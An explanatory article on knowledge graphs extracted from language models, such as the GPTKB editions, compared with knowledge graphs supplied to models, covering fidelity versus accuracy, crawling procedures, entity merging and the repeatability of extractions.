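# Knowledge graphs extracted from language models and knowledge graphs supplied to them

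## Two kinds of knowledge graph and how to tell them apart

A knowledge graph is a collection of statements in which labelled relations (the graph's edges) join named things (its nodes). Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). Adding (Nobel Peace Prize, ceremony city, Oslo) and (Oslo, capital of, Norway) makes a graph with four nodes and three edges. A program can follow these edges from Mandela to Norway, although no single triple connects the two. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines each triple (s, r, o) as a member of E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R is the set of relations. Most working graphs also allow a plain value, such as a date or a postcode, as the object.

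Knowledge graphs are older than today's language models. Wikidata, which volunteers write and maintain, holds 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities, according to *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Language models have given knowledge graphs two more uses. Researchers question a model and record its answers as a graph to see what the model has stored, and developers give a model a graph so that it can look up facts. The resulting files can look identical, but an entry that belongs in one may not belong in the other.

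### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

A language model is a network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. What it learns is stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set by training. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term parametric knowledge for the information that passes from the training data into the parameters. In practice, this is whatever a model can produce from its weights without looking anything up. The paper contrasts it with explicit knowledge, such as a text, a database or a knowledge graph, which a person can open and read. The weights have no entry for Mandela that a person could read, so one has to run the model and see what it produces.

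Not all of this knowledge would fit into triples anyway. Pan and colleagues give the example of a model's grasp of whether a phrase has a positive tone, which cannot be translated into a symbolic formula without loss, whereas the name of the first person on the moon translates easily.

Unlike parametric knowledge, text in the prompt (the material that a user or a program gives the model along with the request) is readable, and an operator can replace it quickly. Parametric knowledge stays as it was when training ended, a limit that Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*. Retrieval-augmented generation takes advantage of how easily the prompt can be changed. A program fetches passages or facts from an outside store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A correct answer alone does not show where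 the model got the fact. A model may name Mandela's prize because the prompt contains the triple, because it learned the fact in training, or both.

The boundary between the two kinds of graph can also shift. Yadav and colleagues count further training and the direct editing of stored facts among the ways of adding outside knowledge, and both change the model's weights. If a developer trains a model on the contents of a graph, the graph is no longer an external source, and how much of it the model retained becomes an ordinary question about parametric knowledge.

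### What would make an edge wrong?

An extracted graph describes what a model has stored or computes, and is built from the model's answers or internal activity. A supplied graph gives a model an outside source of facts. Pan and colleagues divide the research in a similar way, into "LLMs for KGs" and "KGs for LLMs", but their division depends on whether the model helps the graph or the graph helps the model. Their first category therefore includes graphs that a model fills from documents it reads, even though such graphs don't describe the model.

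The format doesn't help tell the two kinds of graph apart either. The main example of an extracted graph is GPTKB, a series of graphs that Hu and others built by questioning OpenAI models. Anyone can download it in a standard file format and search it with SPARQL, the usual query language for knowledge graphs. Its 2026 edition gives each entity an identifier, a label and a short description, as Wikidata does.

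A reader can tell the two kinds apart by asking what would make an edge wrong. The first edition of GPTKB, which Hu and others extracted from the model GPT-4o-mini, contains a triple for the number of children of the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the number is off by one. Its entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham includes a spouse whom the model made up. Both triples would be defects in a reference work, and an editor should remove them. In a description of GPT-4o-mini they may be correct, and changing them would make the description worse. They are also more useful there than the true triples around them, because they show where the model would mislead somebody. Hu and colleagues remark that "belief base" would suit their graph as well as "knowledge base".

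The same question applies to a graph as a whole. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined GPTKB v1.5, a graph extracted from GPT-4.1. Americans account for 31.5% of the nationalities in the graph and 4.3% of the world's population, while Indians account for 3.6% of the nationalities and 18.2% of the population. The comparison is loose because the graph includes people who have died. As a supplied graph, it would be a poor source for questions about India. As an extracted graph, it is not defective in this respect if the skew comes from the model itself, because the skew is then one of the results.

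### One triple in four cases

The invented triple (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss) means that Weiss directs the clinic. This may be true or false, and in either case a given model may or may not hold it. "Hold" here means only that the statement is part of the model's parametric knowledge. A separate section covers the harder question of when such a statement counts as a belief.

| Is the triple true? | Does the model hold it? | An extracted graph should | A supplied graph should |
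|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | contain it | contain it |
| Yes | No | leave it out | contain it |
| No | Yes | contain it, as a finding | leave it out |
| No | No | leave it out | leave it out |

The two kinds of graph differ only where the information in the model differs from the facts. Suppose Weiss became the clinic's director last month, after the model's training ended. The supplied graph needs the new triple, and providing such updates is a large part of why people supply graphs. The extracted graph must omit it, so adding it from the clinic's website would be an error. If the model still encodes the previous director as being in charge, that outdated triple belongs in the extracted graph.

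The word "not" in the table covers two situations. A model may have nothing stored about the clinic, or it may hold a conflicting statement and reject this one. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines a model's belief as a proposition the model considers true, whether or not it is correct. It expresses this as a function that returns True for such propositions and False for all others, so the result is False for both ignorance and rejection. A plain list of triples has the same limitation, because the edge is missing in both situations.

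Mistakes in making an extracted graph can add triples that are false and that the model does not hold, which neither kind of graph should contain. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of the actor Mathieu Amalric, whose notable works include *Munich*. In the model's output, *Munich* refers to the film. If the software that assembles the graph attaches the triple to the city, the graph lists the city as one of Amalric's works, a false claim that was never in the model's output. In a sample of 100 cases where the paper's software had matched a differently worded name to an existing entity, it had picked the wrong entity in 9.

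Two measures follow from the table. Accuracy is how well a graph matches the world, and fidelity is how well it matches the model that it is said to describe. Write G for the triples in the graph, W for the true ones and M for the ones that the model holds. Then:

- the share of the graph that is true is |G ∩ W| / |G|, and the share of the truth that the graph covers is |G ∩ W| / |W|;
- the share of the graph that the model holds is |G ∩ M| / |G|, and the share of the model's holdings that the graph covers is |G ∩ M| / |M|.

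The first line gives the two sides of accuracy, and the second gives the two sides of fidelity. Nobody can list all of W or M, so people estimate these shares from samples or within a narrow subject.

A graph's accuracy and its faithfulness to the model must be measured separately. Ghosh and colleagues put the overall accuracy of GPTKB v1.5 at 75%. At that rate, a sample of 100 triples would contain about 25 false ones. If GPT-4.1 holds all 100, every triple is faithful and the 25 are errors of GPT-4.1. If the 25 arose in the questioning or the assembly and the model holds none of them, only 75 triples are faithful. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, so checking the triples against the web cannot distinguish them.

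A supplied graph needs to be highly accurate. Pan and colleagues report a claimed accuracy of more than 95% for YAGO, a graph that draws on Wikipedia, and say that Google kept its semi-automatic Knowledge Vault out of production partly because it fell short of a desired 99%. No such threshold makes sense for an extracted graph, because a faithful graph of a model that gets many facts wrong should have low accuracy.

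### Mixed cases

Many graphs that involve a language model are hard to classify at first as extracted or supplied. The most common is the graph that a model builds from documents. Wu and colleagues mention one with two million nodes, which its makers built by running the model Qwen2-72B over more than 100,000 research papers on a class of materials. The model is used here to read the papers, so whatever its weights encode about the materials is irrelevant. An edge is wrong if the papers do not support it, or if they support it but are themselves mistaken. The graph therefore belongs with the supplied ones, even though a model built it. One risk is that the model may add a triple from its own weights that no paper contains. Even if that triple is true, it is an error in a graph presented as a report of the papers.

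Wu and colleagues' own system mixes the two kinds more thoroughly. It builds a small graph for each question while the model is answering. One of their questions asks which play Leonard Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances* is ultimately based on. The model first extracts entities and relations from the question. It then extends the graph from its own knowledge, adding (Symphonic Dances, is from, West Side Story). It may also search Wikipedia and Google, which yields (West Side Story, inspired by, Romeo and Juliet), before it reads the answer off the finished graph. One path therefore combines statements from the question, the model's weights and a website.

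The finished graph is meant to give a right answer, so it should be judged on accuracy. The graph from before the search is closer to an extracted one, though the question has influenced it. The search step may replace a false triple with a corrected one, which helps the person asking but removes evidence of the model's error for anyone studying the model. A mixed graph can serve both people only if each triple is labelled with its source and the software keeps the versions it overwrites, so that the earlier graph can be recovered.

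Their results also show that a better graph does not always lead to a better answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the search step raised Llama-4-Scout's accuracy from 14.1% to 37.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of needed facts in its graphs more than doubled, from 22.6% to 49.4%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 25.3% to 23.5%.

A graph extracted from a model can also become a supplied one without any change to its contents. The GPTKB website presents the project both as a way to learn what language models know and as a new way to build general-purpose knowledge bases. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the newest edition, which has 38.4 million triples, and offers tools for answering questions from it and for linking names in a user's own text to its entries. Of 200 triples that people checked, 94.5% were true, 2% (four triples) were false,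 and the rest fell in between. At that rate the whole graph would contain about 770,000 false statements, though an estimate from such a small sample is rough. Each false statement is a possible finding when people read the graph as a description of the model, but an error when they use it as a reference. That risk belongs with the auditing of supplied graphs.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

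An extracted graph need not come from a model's answers. While a language model processes a text, it passes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each small piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A direction often does: give each number in the list a fixed weight, add up the results, and the total may rise whenever the text concerns, say, bridges. Such a direction is a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to find features in bulk. It takes a list of activations x and computes from it a much longer list f, in which nearly all entries are zero. From f it then builds an approximation x̂ of the original. In the basic version, training minimises

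‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f measures how active one feature is. People, or another model, then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong, and the reconstruction always loses something. A graph made from this material may have features as its nodes and, as an edge, the claim that activity in one feature raises activity in another. Nothing in the outside world could make such an edge false, since it concerns only the model's computation, so the notion of accuracy has no hold on it and everything rests on fidelity.

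### Epistemic twins

*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a preprint by Simon Razniewski and colleagues, several of whom also built GPTKB, proposes a general programme for extracting graphs from language models. An epistemic twin is a large symbolic approximation of a language model that people can read. Razniewski and colleagues argue that existing methods find only what the experimenter thought of, because benchmarks test a model on tasks chosen beforehand, and mechanistic interpretability, which traces outputs back to the model's internals, needs a researcher who knows what to look for. A twin would set out a model's factual knowledge, or beliefs, without a prior hypothesis, and auditors could then search it for things nobody had expected.

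Hu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini could supply a good deal of information on art periods and people's hobbies, which a test drawn from existing knowledge bases would have missed because those bases do not cover them. Ghosh and colleagues, who call GPTKB v1.5 a twin of GPT-4.1, add that asking a model directly is a poor alternative to extracting a graph. When they asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knows, it gave no usable figure, whereas the graph contains 1,200,692.

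Their next example raises a problem for the proposal. ChatGPT replied that it knows more males than females, and Ghosh and colleagues mark the reply as false because the graph has 1.16 females for every male. But this assumes that the graph accurately represents what the model knows, which is what needs to be shown. Only about 22% of the people in the graph have a stated gender, and a model may state gender more often for women than for men. The first edition of GPTKB gives some reason to suspect this, since it has 15,000 female gender triples and 8,000 male ones, even though 47% of the first names in it are male and 37% are female. Counts from an extracted graph reflect only what the model wrote in response to a particular prompt. They also depend on the experimenter's assumptions, since someone chose to ask for triples about named entities. Hu and colleagues accept that the wording of the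 prompt affects the result and that the method can only set a lower bound on what a model knows. "Twin" therefore describes the goal, and a graph's fidelity is how close it comes to that goal.

| | Extracted graph | Supplied graph |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To describe what a model has stored or computes | To give a model facts to look up |
| Source | The model's answers or activations | Curated data, documents or other outside records |
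| Standard of correctness | Fidelity: does the model hold this? | Accuracy: is this true? |
| Typical failure | A triple that the questioning or the assembly produced and the model does not hold | A false, outdated or missing triple |

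## Extracting a graph by questioning the model

There are two ways to question a model about what it has stored. In a fixed test, the experimenter chooses a list of facts in advance and checks which ones the model can complete. In open extraction, the experimenter gives the model a starting subject, asks what it can state about that subject, and takes the next subjects from its answers. A fixed test gives a result for every fact on the list, whereas a triple may be missing from an openly extracted graph only because nobody asked the question that would have produced it. But open extraction can find facts that the experimenter would never have listed.

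### LAMA and the limits of fixed tests

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for fixed tests with LAMA (Language Model Analysis), introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They started from known triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), turned each into a sentence with the object left out, and had a model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object. The largest part of LAMA uses 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts and one hand-written sentence template per relation.

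BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 and the best of the six tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in this part. Always guessing each relation's most common object would have scored 22.0%. The score counts only the top-ranked word, but the right word was among the top ten about 60% of the time. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability. Rome ranked first, but the correct answer was Florence, so this counted as a miss.

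Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording of the same question sometimes did better. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work in which a varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. LAMA also accepts only single-token objects (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit) and, as *REAP* (2026) points out, assumes exactly one object per relation. A question about somebody's children may have three answers or none. The LM-KBC competitions, which began in 2022, therefore ask for a set of objects of any size, including an empty set, and a 2026 shared task continues this approach.

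A test covers only the topics its makers thought of, even with better wording and more flexible answers. Hu and colleagues call this limit "availability bias", a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. For instance, the first edition of GPTKB contains 342,000 triples about historical significance, a property that Wikidata lacks, so LAMA's Wikidata questions could not cover it.

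The objection is about coverage, so a fixed test is still just as good at answering a specific question. Someone who wants to know whether a model holds a particular triple about the Harbour Clinic can ask about it in several wordings.

### Recursive crawling

In *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Geva and colleagues extracted a graph from a language model given only one starting subject. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They questioned text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, in two stages. Their program first asked which relations apply to the subject, which for Alan Turing might include "educated at" and "place of birth". It then asked for the objects of each relation and used them as the next subjects. The prompts contained worked examples from Wikidata, but the model could go beyond Wikidata's vocabulary and produced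 triples such as (Boston Celtics, championships, 17).

Cohen and colleagues added two techniques to this loop. They had the model reword each relation and each subject's name, asked the questions again in the new wordings, and kept an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. They also let the model answer "Don't know". On 20 trial subjects, this option raised the share of true triples from 77.5% to 82.9% but cut the number of verified triples per subject from 12.5 to 10.2. Adding the rewordings raised the number to 13.0.

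The "Don't know" option makes the graph more accurate but may make it less faithful to the model. To show the model when to use the option, Cohen and colleagues collected questions it had answered wrongly and put them in the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. In their illustration, the model names the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child. Such an error could be a guess or a falsehood the model learned in training, and they say their method does not distinguish between the two. The prompt therefore discourages both. Discarding guesses is reasonable, but learned falsehoods belong in an extracted graph, and one of their stated aims was to let people see why a model makes certain mistakes.

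The method also requires many requests to the model. The program sends three requests per relation to obtain rewordings, so a subject with ten relations takes 30 requests before the program has asked for any objects. Errors also spread, because a false object becomes a subject and generates more false triples. Cohen and colleagues stopped two steps from the seed for both reasons.

### The GPTKB procedure

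GPTKB uses the same kind of crawl with far fewer requests per subject. Hu and colleagues built the first edition in six steps:

1. Choose a seed, the subject to start from.
2. Send the model the subject's name with a fixed prompt that asks for triples.
3. Have the model sort the objects of those triples into named things, such as MIT, and plain values, such as a date.
4. Put each new named thing in a queue and repeat the questioning with the next subject in line.
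5. Stop at a set number of steps from the seed.
6. Consolidate the result by merging different names for the same relation, class or thing.

The seed in every edition is Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 essay on linked documents anticipated hyperlinks. The crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues consider the choice of seed unimportant because general knowledge is so densely connected, and in a later paper they cite Wikipedia, where one connected component contains more than 93% of the nodes. That comparison is reassuring about well-known subjects, but a subject that appears in none of the model's answers never enters the queue, even if the model has stored a lot about it. An auditor interested in the Harbour Clinic would have to add it as a seed.

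In the elicitation prompt, Hu and colleagues ask the model for all the facts it has about the subject. They suggest 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and they instruct the model to return an empty list if it has no knowledge of the subject. They included these figures because without them the model wrote about as much on obscure subjects as on famous ones. Of the graph's 2.9 million entities, 860,000 have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. These lengths reflect the figures in the prompt, so the length of an entry is a poor guide to how much GPT-4o-mini has stored about the subject.

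Asking only once per subject saves a lot of money, but it gives up the rewordings that Cohen and colleagues used to recover missing facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) notes that models can output only part of their parametric knowledge, and a single prompt is unlikely to obtain even all of that part. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) questions a model about one topic over several turns. The questioning ends after 15 turns at the latest, or earlier if, among other conditions, a turn adds fewer than three new statements or enlarges the collection by less than 1%. This suits a single topic, but it could make a crawl with millions of subjects several times more expensive.

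Sorting the objects keeps the crawl from drifting into translations and other facts about words, as it did in early attempts. Standard tools for recognising names sorted them badly because they are designed for whole sentences and the objects were only short labels, so Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead. Because the crawl follows only named things, whatever the model has stored about unemployment should appear only where unemployment is the object of a triple about something else, such as a book.

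### Where does a crawl stop?

Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl ten steps from the seed. By then the program had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million subjects and received a non-empty answer for half of them. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, call this stopping point arbitrary and examine whether such a crawl would end by itself. To keep the experiment manageable, they restrict the prompts to small topics such as ancient Babylon.

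With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten of the basic Babylon crawls ended by themselves, after an average of about three hours and 1,670 named things. They went about 20 steps deep, twice the limit in the much broader GPTKB crawl. The crawls with gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B also finished. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout was still running with 440,000 named things, and DeepSeek-R1 with 190,000. Much of this material was invented or off topic, including an entry for Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. A smaller model, Teuken 7B, kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, and each longer version counted as a new thing to ask about.

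The language of the prompt also affected whether the crawl ended. With GPT-4.1-mini, it ended in seven of ten languages, but in Italian, German and French the model kept producing slight variations of entities it had already named. In Italian, for example, "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". A bigger graph therefore does not prove that a model has stored more. When a crawl ends, it has exhausted what the prompt can obtain from the model, which may be less than the model has stored.

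### Merging names after the crawl

The answers of GPT-4o-mini contained 788,000 names for relations, among them instanceOf, isA and InstanceOf. To merge these, Hu and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program goes through the names from the most frequent to the least. For each name r, it finds the most similar name among the more frequent ones and merges r into it if their similarity is above

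threshold(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f_max, kept between 0.75 and 0.95,

where f(r) is the number of times r occurs and f_max is the number for the most frequent name. With three million occurrences for the most frequent name, which is roughly the figure for instanceOf, a relation with fewer than about 3,000 occurrences needs a similarity of only 0.75. One with more than about 25,000 needs 0.95. Rare names therefore merge more easily. This removes a lot of clutter, but it can also erase an unusual distinction that the model actually made. The procedure left 567,000 relations, and the same method, applied to classes, reduced 103,000 of them to 4,715.

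The search for duplicate entries was much more limited, because comparing millions of entries with one another takes too long. The program compared only people with the same birth date. It treated two entries as duplicates if their names were similar enough and 30% of their triples were identical. It did not check rivers, so the Elbe appears under five names, three with a length of 1,094 km and two with 1,091 km. Merging these entries and keeping only one length would have hidden this inconsistency in GPT-4o-mini's answers.

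*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second run of the procedure, this time with GPT-4.1. Consolidation in this run covers relations and classes but still leaves some obvious pairs unmerged. For example, "person", with 1,077,803 members, and "human", with 138,646, remain separate classes.

### Munich, the city and the film

Both of these editions identify a thing by its name, which causes errors when two things share a name, as with the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. Merging names at the end cannot fix this, because that step can only join names, not split one name between two things. The program also queries the model about "Munich" only once, without specifying the city or the film, so the query may not cover the film.

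In GPTKB 2.0, from August 2026, the identifiers and descriptions allow two things to share a label. The program merges names during the crawl instead of afterwards, and it uses the triple in which a name turned up to work out what the name refers to. Suppose that the graph already contains the city, with the identifier E21335 and a description as the capital of Bavaria. GPT-5.1 now answers a question about the actor Mathieu Amalric, and one of its triples is (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). Hu and colleagues have the program proceed as follows:

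1. GPT-5-mini reads "Munich" together with the whole triple and classifies it as a named thing. The triple matters because a label can go either way: 01099 is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden and a band in a triple about one of its members.
2. An embedding model fetches the five entries whose labels are most similar to "Munich". GPT-5-mini sees these entries with their descriptions, next to the Amalric triple, and chooses one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". An actor's notable work is unlikely to be a city, so it should choose "none of the above".
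3. GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new thing from the triple, in this case a film from 2005.
4. A second round of matching considers only entries with exactly the label "Munich" and compares descriptions. This round is for very common names such as "Faculty of Law", which belongs to 309 entries, so that five candidates chosen by label could easily leave out the right one.
5. If there is still no match, the film gets its own identifier, E854833. When its turn in the queue comes, the prompt includes the description, so GPT-5.1 gives facts about the film.

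In a smaller trial without the second round, duplicates built up and some new things were merged into existing entries. The whole arrangement makes the list of Eurozone members much more accurate. The real number is 21, while a graph that identifies things by name has 365 and GPTKB 2.0 has 30. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

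Merging during the crawl also avoids wasted questions. Hu and colleagues ran both methods on ancient Babylon until each graph had 2,700 entries. In the graph with merging, 883 things had 4,670 names between them, and only 447 of those things appeared in the other graph.

### Speeding up the matching

Merging names during the crawl makes every decision depend on earlier ones. If the program handled "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, neither would be a candidate for merging with the other, and the city would get two entries. Handling the names one at a time would avoid this, but Hu and colleagues estimate that an existing method would take about a year to make 38 million decisions.

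Their compromise, called guarded parallelisation, groups similar names that are waiting for a decision. The program picks the name that came up earliest in each group. If that name has been through matching more than 50 times, the graph very probably has an entry for it, so all the waiting triples with that name can go ahead together. Otherwise, only one goes ahead and the rest wait for the outcome.

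The program also caches its decisions for reuse. Once a combination of relation and object name, such as hasMajorCity and "Munich", has occurred more than 50 times and has always led to the same entry, the program links further cases without consulting a model. The rule for relations and classes is looser. They get one round of matching, and the program reuses any name already in the graph, since relation and class names seldom have two meanings. Caching reduces the number of model calls, but the program would miss an unusual use of a familiar combination.

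### The three runs compared

| | First edition | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that stated the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | 32,000 | 67,000 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
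| Cost of model calls | about $3,500, with trial runs | $14,136 | $6,992 |

A thousand triples cost about 3.5 cents in the first edition of GPTKB, 14 cents in v1.5 and 18 cents in 2.0. The models had different prices, so these figures do not isolate the cost of better merging. Hu and colleagues report that in GPTKB 2.0, asking GPT-5.1 for facts took about a million calls and 59.5% of the money, while sorting, describing and matching the named things took 45.3 million calls and 38.8%.

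The entity counts are not quite comparable either. GPTKB 2.0 lists 1.6 million entities, but the program asked GPT-5.1 about only a million of them. The other 600,000 or so are in the graph because they appeared as objects in other entities' triples. The program never asked about them, so the lack of triples with them as subjects is not evidence of what GPT-5.1 has stored.

Budget was also the reason Hu and colleagues questioned GPT-4o-mini rather than GPT-4o, a stronger model. They estimated that a run with GPT-4o would have cost $825,000. Each graph describes the model that supplied its facts, so a newer model needs a new run.

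### Structure that comes from the procedure

Hu and colleagues base the design of GPTKB 2.0 on the claim that language models "natively possess no representation of entities". They reason that models learn from strings of text, which contain no stable identifiers for the things they refer to. Taken literally, the claim is doubtful. The method works only if GPT-5.1 gives facts about the film Munich when the prompt describes the film and facts about the city when it describes the city, so something in the model must keep the two apart once the context is clear. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that the identifier E854833 is not in the weights and that the software created the node that carries it. On this reading, the two nodes called Munich in the graph are evidence that GPT-5.1 can separate the two meanings in context, but not that it stores the facts about them separately.

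The prompt imposes structure too. It requires at least one class for every subject, even if the model would not have classified the subject unprompted. It also requires triples, which relate only two things, so facts that involve more than two fit awkwardly. For example, GPTKB 2.0 contains (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), where Dresden is part of the relation's name. A program that follows edges would find no link to Dresden in this triple, although GPT-5.1's output clearly relates the two cities.

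In the first edition, the class hierarchy came from separate prompts. GPT-4o-mini drafted a general hierarchy, rated each class's generality from 1 to 10, and then inserted the classes one by one, sometimes adding new intermediate classes. The hierarchy's edges therefore come from the model arranging classes on request, not from its output about subjects in the crawl.

GPTKB 2.0 lowered the number of triples suggested in the prompt for very popular subjects to between 25 and 50 or more. With this prompt and a sample of 100 subjects, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples per subject, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8. The prompt was the same for all three, so the differences must come from the models. It is less clear whether they reflect how much each model has stored or only how much it tends to write.

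Three models contributed to GPTKB 2.0, which Hu and colleagues describe as an epistemic twin of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 stated the facts and wrote the descriptions. GPT-5-mini sorted the objects and decided which names to merge, in more than 40 calls for every request for facts. Qwen3-Embedding-4B selected the candidates for matching, and GPT-5-mini could choose only from those candidates.

Hu and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini because it was cheaper and did about as well as GPT-5.1 on test cases. In matching, each model was right in 99 of 100 cases, so they disagreed in at most two. In sorting, GPT-5-mini was right in 96 cases and GPT-5.1 in 93, so they disagreed in at least three. At that rate, the two models would have sorted about a million objects differently over the 33.7 million sorting calls in the full run. The tests also measured agreement with human judgement, whereas fidelity requires agreement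 with GPT-5.1.

This matters more for paths through the graph than for single triples. GPT-5.1 produced (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple), and GPT-5-mini matched The Big Apple to New York City. Any path from Emerald City through New York City therefore depends on that match. GPT-5.1 would probably produce the same match, but the graph alone doesn't show this.

Mistakes in merging are harder to undo in GPTKB 2.0 than in the first edition, where a researcher could discard the merges and go back to GPT-4o-mini's raw answers. Each merge now affects which subjects the program asks about next, so if the film had merged with the city, there might be no answers about the film to go back to. The descriptions carry a similar risk. If GPT-5.1 invents a thing, it then writes a description of it, and the next prompt presents that description as though the thing existed. The prompt still allows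 an empty list, but the description gives the model material for inventing more triples.

Readers can check some of this on the GPTKB website, where Hu and colleagues show the candidates that GPT-5-mini considered for each entry. For each alternative name, they also show the triple it came from and the prompt that led to the merge. An auditor who finds a surprising path can trace it back to GPT-5.1's wording and then ask GPT-5.1 about the connection.

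## Measuring how repeatable and accurate an extracted graph is

Hu and colleagues made each edition of GPTKB in a single run costing thousands of dollars, so the graphs do not show how much a second run would have differed. Giordano and Razniewski studied this by repeatedly crawling small topics, in the same experiments that showed which crawls end by themselves. All the experiments together cost about $80 in calls to OpenAI. They compared runs with one another but did not measure accuracy, which other work on GPTKB covers. Repeatability and accuracy are both easier to measure than fidelity, because researchers can check repeatability against a second run and accuracy against a web search.

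### Ten identical crawls

The small graphs, which Giordano and Razniewski call miniGPTKBs, cover ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. They crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, using the same settings each time and a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token. For Babylon, they ran further crawls varying the seed, the language of the prompt, the temperature or the model. They did not merge different names for the same entity afterwards, so "Marduk" and "God Marduk" count as two entities.

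Their simplest measure is yield, the number of entities (or triples, or relations) in a run. To express how much the yield varies, they divide its standard deviation by its mean. The second measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of entities that two runs share divided by the number of different entities in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This counts only identical names. The third measure, semantic match, compares the embeddings of names and counts an entity as matched if the other run contains one whose name has a similarity of at least 0.95. The score is the average of the two runs' matched shares.

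In one example, one run yields Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another yields Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs contain four different names and share one, so the overlap is 0.25. Semantic matching also pairs Marduk Temple with Temple of Marduk, so two of the three entities in the first run and both in the second have a match, for an average of 83.3%.

The ten runs on Babylon produced similar numbers of entities, averaging about 1,670 with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean. Their contents varied much more, with an average overlap of 0.33 and a semantic match of 58.3%. Runs on the narrower topics agreed more with each other. *The Big Bang Theory* had an overlap of 0.41 and a semantic match of 61.3%, and the DAX 40 had an overlap of 0.51 and a semantic match of 69.0%.

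### How much of a run comes back?

It is tempting to read an overlap of 0.33 as a third of each run recurring in the next, and Giordano and Razniewski do so. The true share is higher, because the entities that the runs do not share count twice in the denominator, once for each run. If two runs have n entities each and share s of them, then J = s / (2n − s), and the share of one run that recurs in the other is

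s / n = 2J / (1 + J)

With J = 0.33 this comes to 0.66 / 1.33, or about half. For the DAX 40 it is about two thirds.

The correction also makes the semantic match less reassuring. Identical names count as perfect semantic matches, so the 58.3% already includes the half or so that recurs exactly, and allowing for differences in wording adds only eight or nine percentage points. Most of the mismatch on Babylon therefore seems to have other causes, although Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". When they compared the first two runs, 1,060 entities from the first had no exact counterpart in the second, and only 152 of these had a semantic match there.

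They also manually checked 20 entities from the first run that the second seemed to lack. Five were in the second run under slightly different names. Two were there, but GPT-4.1-mini had classified them as plain values instead of entities. In three cases, the second run either lacked the relation that had led to the entity or used a different name for the subject it had come from. The other ten, including the king Tushratta and the Valley of the Kings, were missing because the entities leading to them were also missing. The program never queried GPT-4.1-mini about Tushratta in the second run, so his absence is not evidence that the model could generate fewer facts about him.

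Triples recur less often than entities. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, of which 1,160 appeared in all ten. The published counts imply that, on average, 36% of a run's triples recur in any one other run and 28% appear in none of the other nine. The number of triples about Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40, and two runs shared only three. He was the seed, so the program asked about him in every run, and the variation came from the model giving different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Results for the goddess Ereshkigal were much steadier, with all ten triples from one run recurring in seven others.

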